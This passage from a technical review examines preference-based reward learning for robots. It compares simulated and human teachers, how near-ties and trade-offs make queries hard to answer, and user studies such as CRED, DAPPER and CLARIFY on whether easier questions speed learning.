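In the experiments above, every teacher erred in the same way. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with several kinds of flawed teacher. Each differs from a perfect teacher in only one respect, so researchers can isolate the effect of that flaw.

| Teacher | Fault | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the choice rule with β = 1 | Often poor results |
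| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries, however obvious | Often poor results |
| Tie-declaring | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close | Good results, sometimes better than with a perfect teacher |
| Skipping | Discards a query if neither clip earns enough reward | Good results, sometimes better than with a perfect teacher |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 90% of the weight of the next | No stated conclusion |

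The short-sighted teacher represents someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight and the first half only 7%.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained directly on the true reward. Wrong labels did much more damage than missing or neutral ones. A standard remedy, which treats each label as 95% certain instead of 100%, barely helped.

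On the four-legged walking task, teachers that declared ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect teacher. Declaring ties plausibly helped because the perfect teacher's forced choices look like firm preferences.

One result on the same task seems to favour hard questions. Lee and colleagues had the program ask the tie-declaring teacher about the pairs whose outcome the program was least sure of. It received more "equal" answers than when it chose pairs at random, yet the resulting agents performed better. But this teacher recognises every near-tie and reports it correctly, so no question is hard for it. A person who has to guess, or who gives up, might be less useful.

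### Teachers who guess at near-ties

Lee and colleagues' program measured its uncertainty in two ways. In one, which is especially common, it trained several reward models on the same answers and asked about the pair on which their predictions differed most. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximate proof that this rule favours pairs with similar rewards.

Disagreement leads a program towards clips of similar quality because the choice curve is steepest at a tie. If the models' estimates of a reward gap range from −1 to 1, the probabilities they predict of the teacher picking A range from 27% to 73%. If the estimates range from 3 to 5, the probabilities range only from 95% to 99%. Clips of similar quality may still look quite different. The proof assumes that a model's errors on the two clips are independent, which can't be true of nearly identical clips because each model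 would give both almost the same score.

Mu and colleagues propose a method, also called S-EPOA, in which the agent first practises a variety of behaviours without reward. The program then looks for pairs of clips that come from behaviours with different expected rewards and on which the reward models disagree. The simulated teacher guesses whenever the full runs containing the two clips earn similar rewards. In the hardest setting, this happens when the rewards differ by less than 30% of the recent average.

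In that setting, the teacher could tell the pair apart in 24% of queries on a two-legged running task when queries were chosen by disagreement alone, and in 46% with S-EPOA. On a four-legged walking task, S-EPOA raised the share only from 36% to 38%. Even with S-EPOA, the teacher guessed on more than half of the queries in all four tasks for which the paper gives figures.

S-EPOA learned better than the other methods in most tasks, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its average score was higher than that of SURF, an earlier method, with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. Each difference was smaller than the standard deviation across runs of at least one of the two methods.

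S-EPOA also learned faster when the teacher never guessed. Mu and colleagues credit its more distinguishable questions, but every question is equally easy for a teacher that never errs. The practice phase is a more likely explanation, since it improved results considerably even when the program chose questions by disagreement alone.

### Teachers who skip near-ties

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu et al., 2025) used a teacher that skips a pair of clips if the gap between their rewards is too small. In one setting, the gap had to be at least half the average reward of a clip. The paper's method leaves skipped pairs out of the reward model's training data but uses them to learn which pairs are unclear. It places trajectories on a kind of map, with the two in a skipped pair close together and two that are clearly different far apart. It then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common,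 and from these picks the ones on which its reward models disagree most.

The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, which chooses queries by disagreement without the map, and with MR, a plain baseline. A clear query is one the teacher does not skip. Success is the share of attempts in which the trained agent completes the task.

| Task | Measure | MR | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | Clear queries | 47% | 32% | 76% |
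| Turn a dial | Success | 14% | 57% | 78% |
| Hammer a nail | Clear queries | 50% | 13% | 63% |
| Hammer a nail | Success | 0.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Sweep an object into place | Clear queries | 37% | 26% | 69% |
| Sweep an object into place | Success | 23% | 61% | 68% |

CLARIFY had the highest share of clear questions and the highest success rates. But OPRL had the lowest share and still did much better than MR, so the share of clear questions can't explain the results alone. Mu and colleagues also tried choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear. Success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suspect the questions had become too similar.

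CLARIFY's advantage was large when queries were scarce. On the dial task, it reached 60% success with 100 queries, while the comparison method reached 57% with 1,000. The paper calls that method MR, but its figures for 1,000 queries match OPRL's in the main results, so the label is probably a mistake.

Mu and colleagues then answered queries themselves in place of the simulated teacher, giving 100 answers in each of three runs per method on a two-legged walking task. With CLARIFY, they could answer 63% of the queries, their answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time, and the agents' average score was 421. With OPRL, the figures were 53%, 67% and 266. These differences are encouraging, but the researchers had a stake in the result, and they mention no step to hide from themselves which method had chosen a pair.

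### Assuming the wrong β

A learner also needs a value of β, which may differ from the teacher's. With comparisons alone, a wrong β does no harm if the learner can rescale the rewards to compensate. A wrong β matters when something else fixes the scale of the rewards, such as a list of candidate rewards or a second type of feedback.

Suppose the household robot is again deciding between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s, and its owner has a β of 1, so the owner answers even the best question correctly only 55% of the time. If the robot assumes β is 4, it expects a correct answer 69% of the time. It then expects to gain 0.11 bits from the question instead of 0.007, so it would ask even if it required a gain of at least 0.1 bits per question.

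The robot would also give the answers too much weight. It would reach 96% confidence once one speed was ahead by four answers, which would take about 15 questions on average, but it would then be right only 69% of the time. A robot that assumed too low a β would keep asking after it had enough evidence. That wastes the owner's time but is less likely to leave the robot with the wrong speed.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends estimating β from data for each type of feedback instead of using a default. In simulations and a study with real people, fitting β led to better learned rewards. Fitting helped even when the teacher's errors were systematic biases that the choice rule does not describe. β also affected which type of feedback was most informative. When the teacher performed very badly, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations,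 even with the same β for both.

### When the teacher and the learner share a formula

The main weakness of most of these simulations is that they are circular. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated teachers answer according to the choice rule, and the learner uses the same rule to predict how reliable each answer will be. In the main experiments, the learner also has the correct parameter values. Its predictions about the teacher's mistakes are therefore guaranteed to be correct, which they would not be with people. The simulations do show that the method still works when the program considers only 100 candidate rewards at a time and plans one question ahead, but they can't show that people find its questions easier.

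S-EPOA has a similar advantage. Its simulated teacher guesses when two runs earn similar rewards, and the program chooses pairs by estimating the difference in reward. CLARIFY depends less on the teacher and the program sharing a formula, because it learns from whichever pairs the teacher skips. In principle, it could learn to avoid clips with a bad camera angle. But its simulated teacher skips pairs only when the difference in reward is small, so the simulations don't test whether it can learn to avoid such clips.

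Several of these papers agree that near-ties slow learning, but this is weak evidence about people because each research team programmed its teacher to have trouble with near-ties. This objection applies less to B-Pref, because its learner assumes the standard choice rule while most of its teachers break that rule in ways that the learner's model doesn't account for.

Failures in simulation are more informative than successes. If a method learns slowly from an artificial teacher whose errors are exactly the kind it assumes, it is unlikely to do better with people, who also make other kinds of errors. Bıyık and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against volume removal.

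Simulated answers also take no time. These experiments all measure learning speed per query, so they can't show whether easier questions save people time or effort.

### What a fairer simulation would include

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of the teacher faults they simulate matches real behaviour on its own, and point out that researchers could easily combine them. A fairer simulation would combine faults without giving the learner information about which ones the teacher has. It would also vary β between teachers, because people differed widely in the tilted-bar experiment.

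Fatigue would make β fall during a session. If β dropped from 1 to 0.5, a teacher's accuracy on pairs with a gap of 2 points would fall from 88% to 73%. This could be a particular problem when questions are chosen by information gain, because clear questions tend to come first and near-ties later, so the teacher would face the hardest questions when most tired.

Inattention would cause errors on obvious questions too. B-Pref's mistaken teacher makes such errors independently of one another, whereas a person who looks away may give ten careless answers in a row. If the program chooses its questions in batches, those answers could all concern the same part of the reward.

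The teacher should also make more mistakes when a comparison involves a trade-off. Suppose that in one pair, the first clip is 2 points better on speed and equal on everything else. In a second pair, the first clip is 5 points better on speed but 3 points worse on distance from the wine glasses. The net gap is 2 points in both pairs, so the standard rule gives both an accuracy of 88%. A more realistic teacher might be right only 73% of the time on the second pair, because weighing the two differences takes more effort. Researchers would need experiments with people to estimate the size of this effect, as they would for fatigue and inattention.

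Even without such experiments, researchers could generate the answers with a different rule from the one the learner assumes. For example, the teacher could follow Nadagouda and colleagues' rule, under which two options far from the ideal in opposite directions are hard to compare. A learner that assumed the standard rule might consider those questions easy and ask them often. If it still learned faster than one that asked random questions, its success would not depend on having the right formula for the teacher's mistakes.

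## Experiments on whether people err more when options are close

People answer less reliably when two options are close in value, as the simulations assumed. But they also struggle when the options differ quite a bit in value if choosing means trading one feature against another. In one experiment with phone plans, the difference in value explained almost none of the variation in people's choices, while a measure that accounted for trade-offs explained about a third.

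### Judging a robot's posture

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) tested people before testing a method for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. They set the goal as a level body 45 cm high so that they could check people's answers. They trained a simulated robot to walk in 25 postures, combining five heights from 29 to 61 cm with five tilts from −8 to 8 degrees. Participants saw a reference video of the target posture above videos of two candidates, and answered "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide". Five people answered the same 105 questions, each in a different random order.

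The right answer was the posture with the smaller distance from the target, defined as

distance = (height error / 40 cm + tilt error / 20°) / √2

A level body 8 cm too high and a body tilted 4 degrees at the right height are both at a distance of 0.14. The gap between two candidates is the difference between their distances, and it ranges from 0 to about 0.57.

| Gap | "Can't decide" | Accuracy of the other answers |
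|---|---|---|
| Smallest | about 60% | above 80% |
| Above 0.3 | some, depending on the person | 100% |
| Above 0.4 | none | 100% |

Accuracy on the smallest gaps looks high partly because people could decline to answer. If they had guessed on the questions they declined, they would have been right about 62% of the time (80% of the 40% they answered, plus half of the 60% they declined).

Some of the errors may also be disagreements. Participants had to consider both height and tilt but could weigh them as they liked, whereas the formula weighs them equally. Suppose one robot is level but 16 cm too high, and the other is at the right height but tilted by 4 degrees. The formula ranks the tilted robot higher. A participant who finds any tilt ugly would prefer the level one, and the researchers would count that as a mistake.

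The experiment also can't separate the effect of a small gap from the effect of a trade-off between height and tilt. If the trained robots matched their intended postures, the possible gaps are 0, 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 and 0.57, and trade-offs occur only at 0 and 0.14. In every pair with a larger gap, one robot is at least as good on both features, so people may have found these pairs easy because they didn't have to weigh one feature against the other. Still, some participants remained undecided on gaps between 0.2 and 0.4, where there are no trade-offs, so the size of the visible difference probably matters too.

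### From thresholds to queries

Kadokawa and colleagues used these results to build three simulated annotators, which answer "can't decide" when the gap is below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and never make a mistake above it. Real participants had no sharp cut-off and answered many questions below these thresholds, sometimes wrongly.

Most methods compare clips from a single walking program that improves gradually, so the clips tend to look alike. DAPPER instead trains a new walking program from scratch after every ten queries and compares its clips with those from earlier programs. A separate model, the discriminator, learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs an annotator can tell apart. The new program's reward is based 60% on being distinguishable from earlier programs and 40% on matching the preferences learned so far.

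The discriminator is also meant to decide which earlier program the new one is compared with. But with the published formula and settings, its highest-rated pair is only 0.1% more likely to be chosen than its lowest-rated. If the formula and settings are printed correctly, DAPPER gets its clear questions almost entirely by producing robots that walk differently, rather than by choosing well among the pairs it has.

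The researchers counted how many queries each method needed to bring the robot within 0.02 of the target posture, stopping at 2,000. DAPPER needed hundreds, which they estimated was about a tenth of what earlier methods required. The number rose with the threshold because a less discerning annotator gives fewer usable answers. At a threshold of 0.4, a version of DAPPER without the reward for being distinguishable needed more than three times as many queries, and the method that compared clips from a single program had not learned the posture after 2,000. When the researchers raised the threshold well beyond the range they had observed in people, DAPPER also failed.

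DAPPER also beat the single-program method when the threshold was zero and the annotator could answer every question, so part of its advantage must come from trying more varied behaviour. However, the advantage grew with the threshold, as one would expect if asking answerable questions also helps.

Even with these savings, a session of a hundred queries would last more than two hours. Participants took about seven seconds per answer, so a teacher would spend about 12 minutes answering. The rest of the time would go to training the robot between queries.

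In a further test, the annotator was GPT-5, a commercial AI model whose mistakes the researchers had not programmed. They gave it frames from the videos and used a statistical test to decide when its estimates were too uncertain to count as an answer. With the single-program method, 47% of pairs got no label and 62% of the labels were correct. With DAPPER, 24% of pairs got no label, 85% of the labels were correct, and the robot learned the posture. GPT-5 may not find the same pairs hard as people do, but this result doesn't follow from a formula shared by the annotator and the learner.

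### Equal gaps, unequal difficulty

The economists Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that what makes a comparison hard is having to add up advantages and disadvantages. Their measure of how easy a comparison is divides the gap in value by how much the options differ feature by feature:

ratio = (U_A − U_B) / D

U_A and U_B are the values of the two options, each a weighted sum of features, like the reward in robotics. D is the sum of the absolute weighted differences between the options across all features. If A is better on every feature on which they differ, the ratio is 1 because no disadvantages cancel its advantages. If large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel, the ratio is close to 0.

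The probability of choosing A rises with the ratio. When A is the better option, Shubatt and Yang use

P(A preferred) = 1 − κ − (0.5 − κ)(1 − ratio)^γ

where κ is the error rate that remains when there is no trade-off and γ sets the shape of the curve. Fitted to their experiment with phone plans, κ is 0.09 and γ is 2.36.

The table applies this curve to a household robot whose owner cares about its speed and its distance from the wine glasses. The first two columns give clip A's advantage on each, in points of reward. The logistic rule, with β = 1, depends only on the net gap.

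| Speed | Distance from glasses | Net gap | Ratio | Error, logistic rule | Error, Shubatt and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12% | 9% |
| +5 | −3 | 2 | 0.25 | 12% | 30% |
| +10 | −6 | 4 | 0.25 | 2% | 30% |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 45% | 9% |

The first two pairs have the same gap, so the logistic rule gives them the same error rate. On Shubatt and Yang's account, the trade-off makes errors more than three times as common. Doubling both differences, as in the third pair, doesn't lower the error rate, because the ratio between them stays the same.

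The theory could mislead a roboticist in cases like the last pair. It predicts that a difference of 0.2 points is easy to judge because the clips differ on only one feature, but a viewer may be unable to see so small a difference in a video. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some advantages are more obvious than others and that their measure ignores this. Their participants read exact numbers, so they had no trouble perceiving the features.

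In the phone-plan experiment, people chose between two plans for a customer whose data use they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of charge, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, and the right answer was the cheaper plan. Participants had a 50% chance of a bonus based on how much money one of their choices saved. Each person made 50 choices, including 10 repeats, from a set of 662 problems.

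In a straight-line fit to the results, the error rate was 6% when one plan was better on everything and rose to 32% as the ratio approached zero. Adding the size of the saving to the analysis did not change this relationship, and the saving itself had almost no effect. A logistic model based on the saving alone explained 0.1% of the variation in choices between problems, compared with 32% for the two-parameter curve above.

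That comparison probably makes the logistic rule look worse than other settings would. In nearly 10,000 problems that asked people to choose between gambles, a standard model of preferences with logistic errors explained 54% of the variation in choices across problems, and Shubatt and Yang's model explained 72%. For choices between payments at different dates, the standard model explained 76% and theirs 89%. The gap in value clearly matters in those data, but accounting for trade-offs improves the predictions.

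People differ in how much risk they like, so a surprising choice between gambles may not be a mistake. The economists therefore also analysed an earlier experiment in which Shubatt and Benjamin Enke paid people to choose the gamble with the higher average payout, so every question had a right answer. The fitted error rate rose from 9% without a trade-off to 40% as the ratio approached zero.

The researchers also measured how often people contradicted themselves when a phone-plan question was repeated. The fitted rate rose from about 7% on questions without a trade-off to 26% on the hardest ones. If everyone had the same 32% chance of error on the hardest questions, and each attempt were independent, people would have changed their answer 44% of the time. Some of the gap between 26% and 44% may come from mixing careful and careless participants, but some people probably made the same mistake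 twice.

### Why trade-offs are hard to avoid

If trade-offs cause errors, a designer might show people only pairs that differ on one feature. Bıyık and colleagues proposed a similar method, which penalizes questions less when one feature differs much more than the others. Shubatt and Yang's experiments with people provide evidence that such questions are easier. But these questions are often useless for learning how a person weighs one feature against another.

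Suppose the robot has learned that its owner likes both low speed and distance from the glasses, but not which matters twice as much as the other. If it shows two clips that differ only in speed, the owner will choose the slower one whichever matters more, so the robot learns nothing. To find out, it has to show a pair in which one clip is one unit better on speed and one unit worse on distance. The ratio is then one third, so on the fitted curve the owner answers correctly 75% of the time, and the answer provides 0.19 bits.

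Under the logistic rule, the robot could get more information by enlarging both differences. Multiplying them by four would raise the net gap from 1 point to 4, the owner's accuracy to 98% and the information to 0.87 bits. On Shubatt and Yang's account, accuracy would stay at 75% and the information at 0.19 bits. A program that relies on the logistic rule may therefore ask about extreme trade-offs that it wrongly rates as easy.

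Trade-offs can also distort answers in a consistent direction when people value options one at a time. Shubatt and Yang offered a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, which pay the same on average. In direct choices between safe and risky gambles like these, most people took the safe one. When they stated a cash value for each, they gave the risky gambles higher values. But when they expressed the value as an equivalent chance of winning $24, they gave the safe gambles higher values.

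The economists' explanation is that when people find it hard to compare an option with a scale, they give answers closer to the middle of the scale. A risky gamble is hard to compare with cash, so people give it too high a cash value. A near-certain gamble is hard to compare with a chance of $24, so people value it too highly on that scale instead. Averaging more answers would not remove this bias.

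### The same problem in surveys

Economists and market researchers had to balance how informative a question is against how easy it is to answer long before roboticists did. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between products or treatments described by a list of attributes, and researchers infer how much each attribute matters. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) advises keeping the list short, since long lists confuse people and reduce the information in each answer. But leaving out an attribute that people care about makes their choices look noisier.

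The guide's model divides an option's value into a part the researcher can calculate and a random part the researcher can't observe. Anything missing from the option's description adds to the random part. If a survey about robots mentions speed but not noise, a person who assumes the faster robot is louder may seem to choose erratically even though their preferences are steady. Adding noise level to the description would make this person easier to predict but would also give everyone another trade-off to consider.

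People often change their answers even when the options are well described. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people choose consistently between risky options about 75–85% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, people would be picking their preferred option 85–92% of the time. The paper suggests that people may be inconsistent because they make mistakes or because what they want depends on their circumstances at the time, which is not an error but looks the same in the data.

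Market researchers call deliberately asking about near-ties "utility balance". They use it in conjoint analysis, a family of survey methods for estimating how much each feature adds to a product's value. An adaptive survey estimates these values from a person's first answers, then builds a pair of products that should be about equally attractive to that person. As in reward learning, such questions are appealing because the earlier answers don't predict which option the person will choose.

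Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found problems with using balanced questions, whose options are close in value, in surveys that ask people how much they prefer one product to another. Balanced questions were more likely to be inefficient, and they made minor features seem more important relative to major ones than they really were. In one set of real data, people's response errors on balanced questions were at least as large as on questions fixed in advance, which Hauser and Toubia call contrary to popular wisdom.

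The bias arises because the survey chooses its questions using estimates that contain errors. *Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis, Appendix* explains that a program choosing pairs with a predicted difference near zero will tend to pick ones that look balanced because of random errors in earlier answers. The next answer then differs from the program's prediction, and the resulting correction to its estimates depends on the same errors that led it to choose the question.

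A reward learner that uses Bayes' rule has some protection against this problem. It chooses each question based on answers it has already taken into account, so the choice provides no further evidence about the reward. But this protection depends on an accurate model of how people answer. If the learner underestimates how often people err on trade-offs, it will give those errors too much weight and then use the resulting estimates to choose its next questions.

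### When the programmed reward is the wrong standard

The phone-plan experiment had an indisputable right answer because the task was to save money, but the programmed rewards used as the standard in robotics are easier to dispute. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total programmed reward, called its return, appeared above it. The researchers told the volunteers to use this number only as a reference when a pair was ambiguous.

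The volunteers could see the returns but did not always follow them. Cao and colleagues show a pair of clips and report that in comparisons of this kind, most of the labellers preferred the clip with the lower return. They explain that a movement with a high return can still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how many such pairs there were, so the example doesn't show how common the disagreement is.

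The programmed reward makes this explanation plausible because it depends on how far the window has opened and how close the robot's hand is to the handle, with no term for smooth or direct movement. A volunteer who understands the clips but prefers a tidy movement to a slightly quicker one therefore gives an answer that is wrong when judged by the return.

The mismatch can also make a clear preference look like a near-tie. In a standard walking task that Cao and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper, a four-legged robot earns the full reward for speed at 0.5 m/s and nothing extra for going faster. Two equally upright robots walking at 0.5 m/s and 2 m/s therefore earn the same reward, but a person might strongly and consistently prefer one of them. Researchers who used the programmed reward to measure difficulty would classify the pair as a tie and might take the person's quick answer for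 a guess.

People can appear to err more when programmed returns are close, even if they find the comparisons easy and never make a mistake. When two returns are nearly equal, a small preference for something the reward formula omits is enough to reverse the order, and the person's answer then counts as an error. Kadokawa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving participants a target video and telling them which two features to consider, although they did not specify how to weight them.

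The volunteers' answers were good enough to teach the robot. Cao and colleagues' method starts from a rough hand-written reward and learns corrections to it. With 400 answers per run, robots trained this way opened the window more reliably than those trained with a standard method that started without a hand-written reward. Both methods learned from human answers, so the result doesn't show whether answers that agreed more closely with the programmed return would have worked better.

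Researchers could distinguish mistakes from disagreement by fitting a reward to some of a person's answers and using it to predict the rest. If the fitted reward predicts those answers better than the programmed return does, the person was probably following a standard that the programmed reward leaves out. Random mistakes would not make the fitted reward predict better.

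## User studies of whether easier questions teach faster

Researchers can only test whether easier questions speed up learning by having real people teach a system and then assessing what it learned. In most studies that do this, the method with easier questions also learned a better reward. But its questions were usually more informative too, and in two cases the result improved even though people didn't find the questions easier.

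### Information gain against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain on people as well as on simulated teachers. Fifteen participants taught the simulated car and tossing robot, and twelve taught a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base. To encourage participants to stick to one set of preferences, the researchers first had them rank the features, which were described in plain language. Participants then answered 15 questions from information gain and 15 from volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They had to choose one of two options, with no "about equal" button.

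On average, people rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier than those chosen by volume removal on all three systems. The researchers report that this difference was statistically significant for the two simulated systems. Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants said they couldn't tell apart, a problem that information gain avoided.

At the end, participants saw the best trajectory under each method's learned reward and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the information-gain trajectory matched their preferences better. In both simulations they tended to agree, and the result was statistically significant. The researchers skipped this step for the physical Fetch robot because computing the trajectories would have taken too long, so the results from that robot cover only how easy the questions were.

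A stated preference between two trajectories is a fairly limited measure of learning. It doesn't show how much better one reward is, or whether it would stay better in a new situation. As the paper describes the survey, agreeing always meant favouring information gain, and people are somewhat inclined to agree with survey statements. Swapping the two trajectories at random would have removed this possible bias.

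Volume removal is also a weak baseline. If four of its 15 questions showed identical clips, it had only 11 answers to learn from, and it would have learned more slowly than information gain even with a teacher who never made mistakes. The study would have been more informative with a third set of questions, chosen at random. If random questions are nearly as easy for people as the ones chosen by information gain, as they were for simulated teachers, comparing the two would show how much information helps when difficulty stays about the same.

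### Queries that looked identical

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh describe what went wrong in 2022 when they replaced simulated answers with human ones. Their program chose queries by disagreement, and they write that these queries, which they call "at the margin", may be the most informative in theory. But the two clips in a query often looked identical to people, because they differed only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints.

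Hejna and Sadigh let people skip queries and had the program draw more of its queries at random. Because people still made mistakes, they also trained the robot for longer between rounds of questions, hoping to collect more behaviour based on the current reward. They made all three changes before the experiments they report, so the results don't show how much each one helped.

Those experiments compared the researchers' own method, which started with a reward model trained on earlier tasks, with PEBBLE, an older method that started without that training. One expert user taught robots with both. When the task was to close a window or a door, the user skipped fewer queries with the pre-trained model, and the user's answers matched the programmed reward more often. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the pre-trained model led the robot to interact with objects, which made its behaviours easier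 to tell apart. PEBBLE never learned to close the window but made progress on the door, which a robot can knock shut with its arm.

Four users also taught a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, giving 48 answers per method. The pre-trained model did better for every user, but the researchers found no significant difference in how hard the two methods' queries were. In this task, prior knowledge sped up learning without making the questions easier. Results got worse once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the programmed reward.

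### Clearer trajectories

A program that selects questions by information gain can only choose among the trajectories it has. If these are random movements, even the most informative pair may puzzle the person answering. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates better trajectories to choose from. It draws a varied set of candidate rewards from the learner's current beliefs, works out the best trajectory for each, and asks about the pair with the highest information gain.

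CRED also changes the scene. Suppose the household robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about a short route or about protecting the wine glasses. CRED would arrange a simulated kitchen so that each preference leads to a different route, then compare the two routes.

Twenty-five participants used CRED and two other methods, in random order, answering six queries per task. One of the other methods used information gain, as in the 2019 study, to choose among random trajectories in random scenes. The other found the best behaviour under the robot's current estimate of the reward and showed variations on it. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Participants saw each trajectory as arrows drawn on a picture of the scene.

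Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, so they could compare the learned reward with a fixed standard. They calculated the correlation between the two over a range of feature values, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The table gives the median correlations.

| Measure | CRED | Information gain with random trajectories | Variations on the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
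| Reward correlation, roads | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 on the table task. Information gain with random trajectories had the lowest median for ease, so the 2019 finding that information gain produces easy questions doesn't always hold. It depends on the options the program can choose from and the method it is compared with.

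The road task also offers some evidence that the ease of a question itself affects learning. In simulation, random trajectories in random scenes matched or beat CRED on this task, the only case in which a method using random scenes did so. With people, the same method did clearly worse than CRED. Tung and colleagues point out that these trajectories don't have to reach the goal, and conclude that people find them harder to interpret. A simulated teacher isn't affected because it calculates the reward of each trajectory.

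The results from simulation and from people aren't directly comparable, however. The simulated teachers had ten different sets of preferences and answered many more than six queries, while the participants all followed the same instructions. The standard also included details that participants weren't told. In the road task, it penalised asphalt with a weight of 5, grass with 2 and the length of the route with 1. Participants knew only that the robot should avoid asphalt and that crossing grass might use more energy. A participant who preferred a very long detour to crossing grass would lower the score without making a mistake.

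### Better targeting and better instructions

Merker and colleagues varied the choice of questions and the instructions separately. Their robot started with faulty demonstrations of how to carry coffee, which neglected one feature: the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other. With the ordinary prior beliefs, the robot relied on the demonstrations for every feature. With the "informed prior", it relied on them for every feature except the neglected one, so its questions concentrated on that feature.

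The second change was an explanation, given before the queries, that named the neglected feature and asked participants to focus on it. Twelve people taught the robot under all four combinations, with or without the informed prior and with or without the explanation. Each combination involved ten queries for each of two tasks, so each person answered 80.

The researchers scored each learned reward by the average true reward of its 20 top-ranked test trajectories, normalised by the range in the test set. After ten queries, the informed prior and the explanation each improved the score by a similar amount. Using both improved the score more than expected from their separate effects.

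| Condition | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior only | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation only | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The informed prior improved learning but had no detectable overall effect on workload or ease. The explanation improved all three. Participants also tended to rank the conditions with an explanation higher, but with 12 participants this could easily be chance.

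The explanation made the questions easier, but it also changed what the answers meant, so ease may not be the only reason it helped. Answers that balance four objectives give a little information about each, so participants who looked only at the laptop gave more information about the one feature the robot needed to learn. The robot also interpreted the answers differently, assuming that participants had ignored everything else.

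The paper's simulations suggest that this focus matters by itself. Simulated teachers feel no effort, yet when they attended only to the neglected feature, their answers quickly taught the robot about it. The advantage didn't always last. With a single neglected feature, a robot that used both the informed prior and the explanation reached its best score after a few queries and then got worse. With the ordinary starting beliefs, the robot eventually did worse with the explanation than without it. The focused answers didn't show how to balance the neglected feature against the others.

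The user study stopped at ten queries, so it can't show whether people would run into the same problem with more. Some participants noticed the limitation anyway. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

The study's setup also favoured both changes, because the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. In practice, a robot would have to work this out, and mistakes would misdirect both its questions and its explanations. The faulty demonstrations came from a simulated teacher and were the same for every participant, which makes the comparison between conditions more precise but does not show how much the benefit would vary with other demonstrations.

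Merker and colleagues also asked whether answering queries takes less effort than giving more demonstrations. They compared workload in the two conditions with explanations to workload in their earlier study, in which 12 other people received explanations and then corrected the robot by moving its arm by hand. Answering queries was much less physically demanding (a score of 3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could be due to chance. Without the physical scale, the gap shrank to 20.1 against 22.7.

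Participants were not randomly assigned to queries or demonstrations, so other differences between the two studies may have affected the scores. The explanations seem to matter as much as the format, since queries without an explanation had workload scores of about 25, no lower than the 24.2 for demonstrations with one.

### The order of questions

A question's difficulty can also depend on the question before it. If the household robot asks about the wine glasses, then about the height of its arm, then about the glasses again, its owner has to change focus every time. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) introduced a strategy that tries to reduce the teacher's workload by considering how each question follows from the last. The study compared this strategy with uncertainty sampling, which asks about whatever the learner is least sure of, and with a hybrid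 of the two.

In a study by Racca and colleagues, 26 people taught a small humanoid robot called NAO. The researchers describe a hybrid strategy for choosing questions as a good compromise between learning performance and the workload people experienced. No compromise would have been needed if the questions that took the least effort had also taught the robot fastest, so the study is evidence against assuming that easier questions always speed up learning. Racca's doctoral thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), reports that the choice of strategy also affected people's error rates and response times.

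Another option is to start with easy requests and make them gradually harder. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 people, who used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube around an obstacle to a goal. The study randomly assigned each person to one of two methods. One first requested demonstrations that started near the goal, then moved the starting point further away. The other, EARLY, requested demonstrations from wherever the robot was most uncertain. Each person had to give ten successful demonstrations.

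The median session took about 40% as long with the gradual method as with EARLY, and everyone in the gradual group finished before anyone in the EARLY group. The median number of failed attempts was 5 with the gradual method and 11 with EARLY. Yet the two groups reported similar workloads. Hou and colleagues suspect that the awkward joystick dominated people's impressions.

The time saved may have little to do with mental effort. A demonstration that starts near the goal is shorter and leaves less room for error. The researchers also measured time from the start of the robot's training to the end of the tenth successful demonstration, so the total includes any time people spent waiting for the robot.

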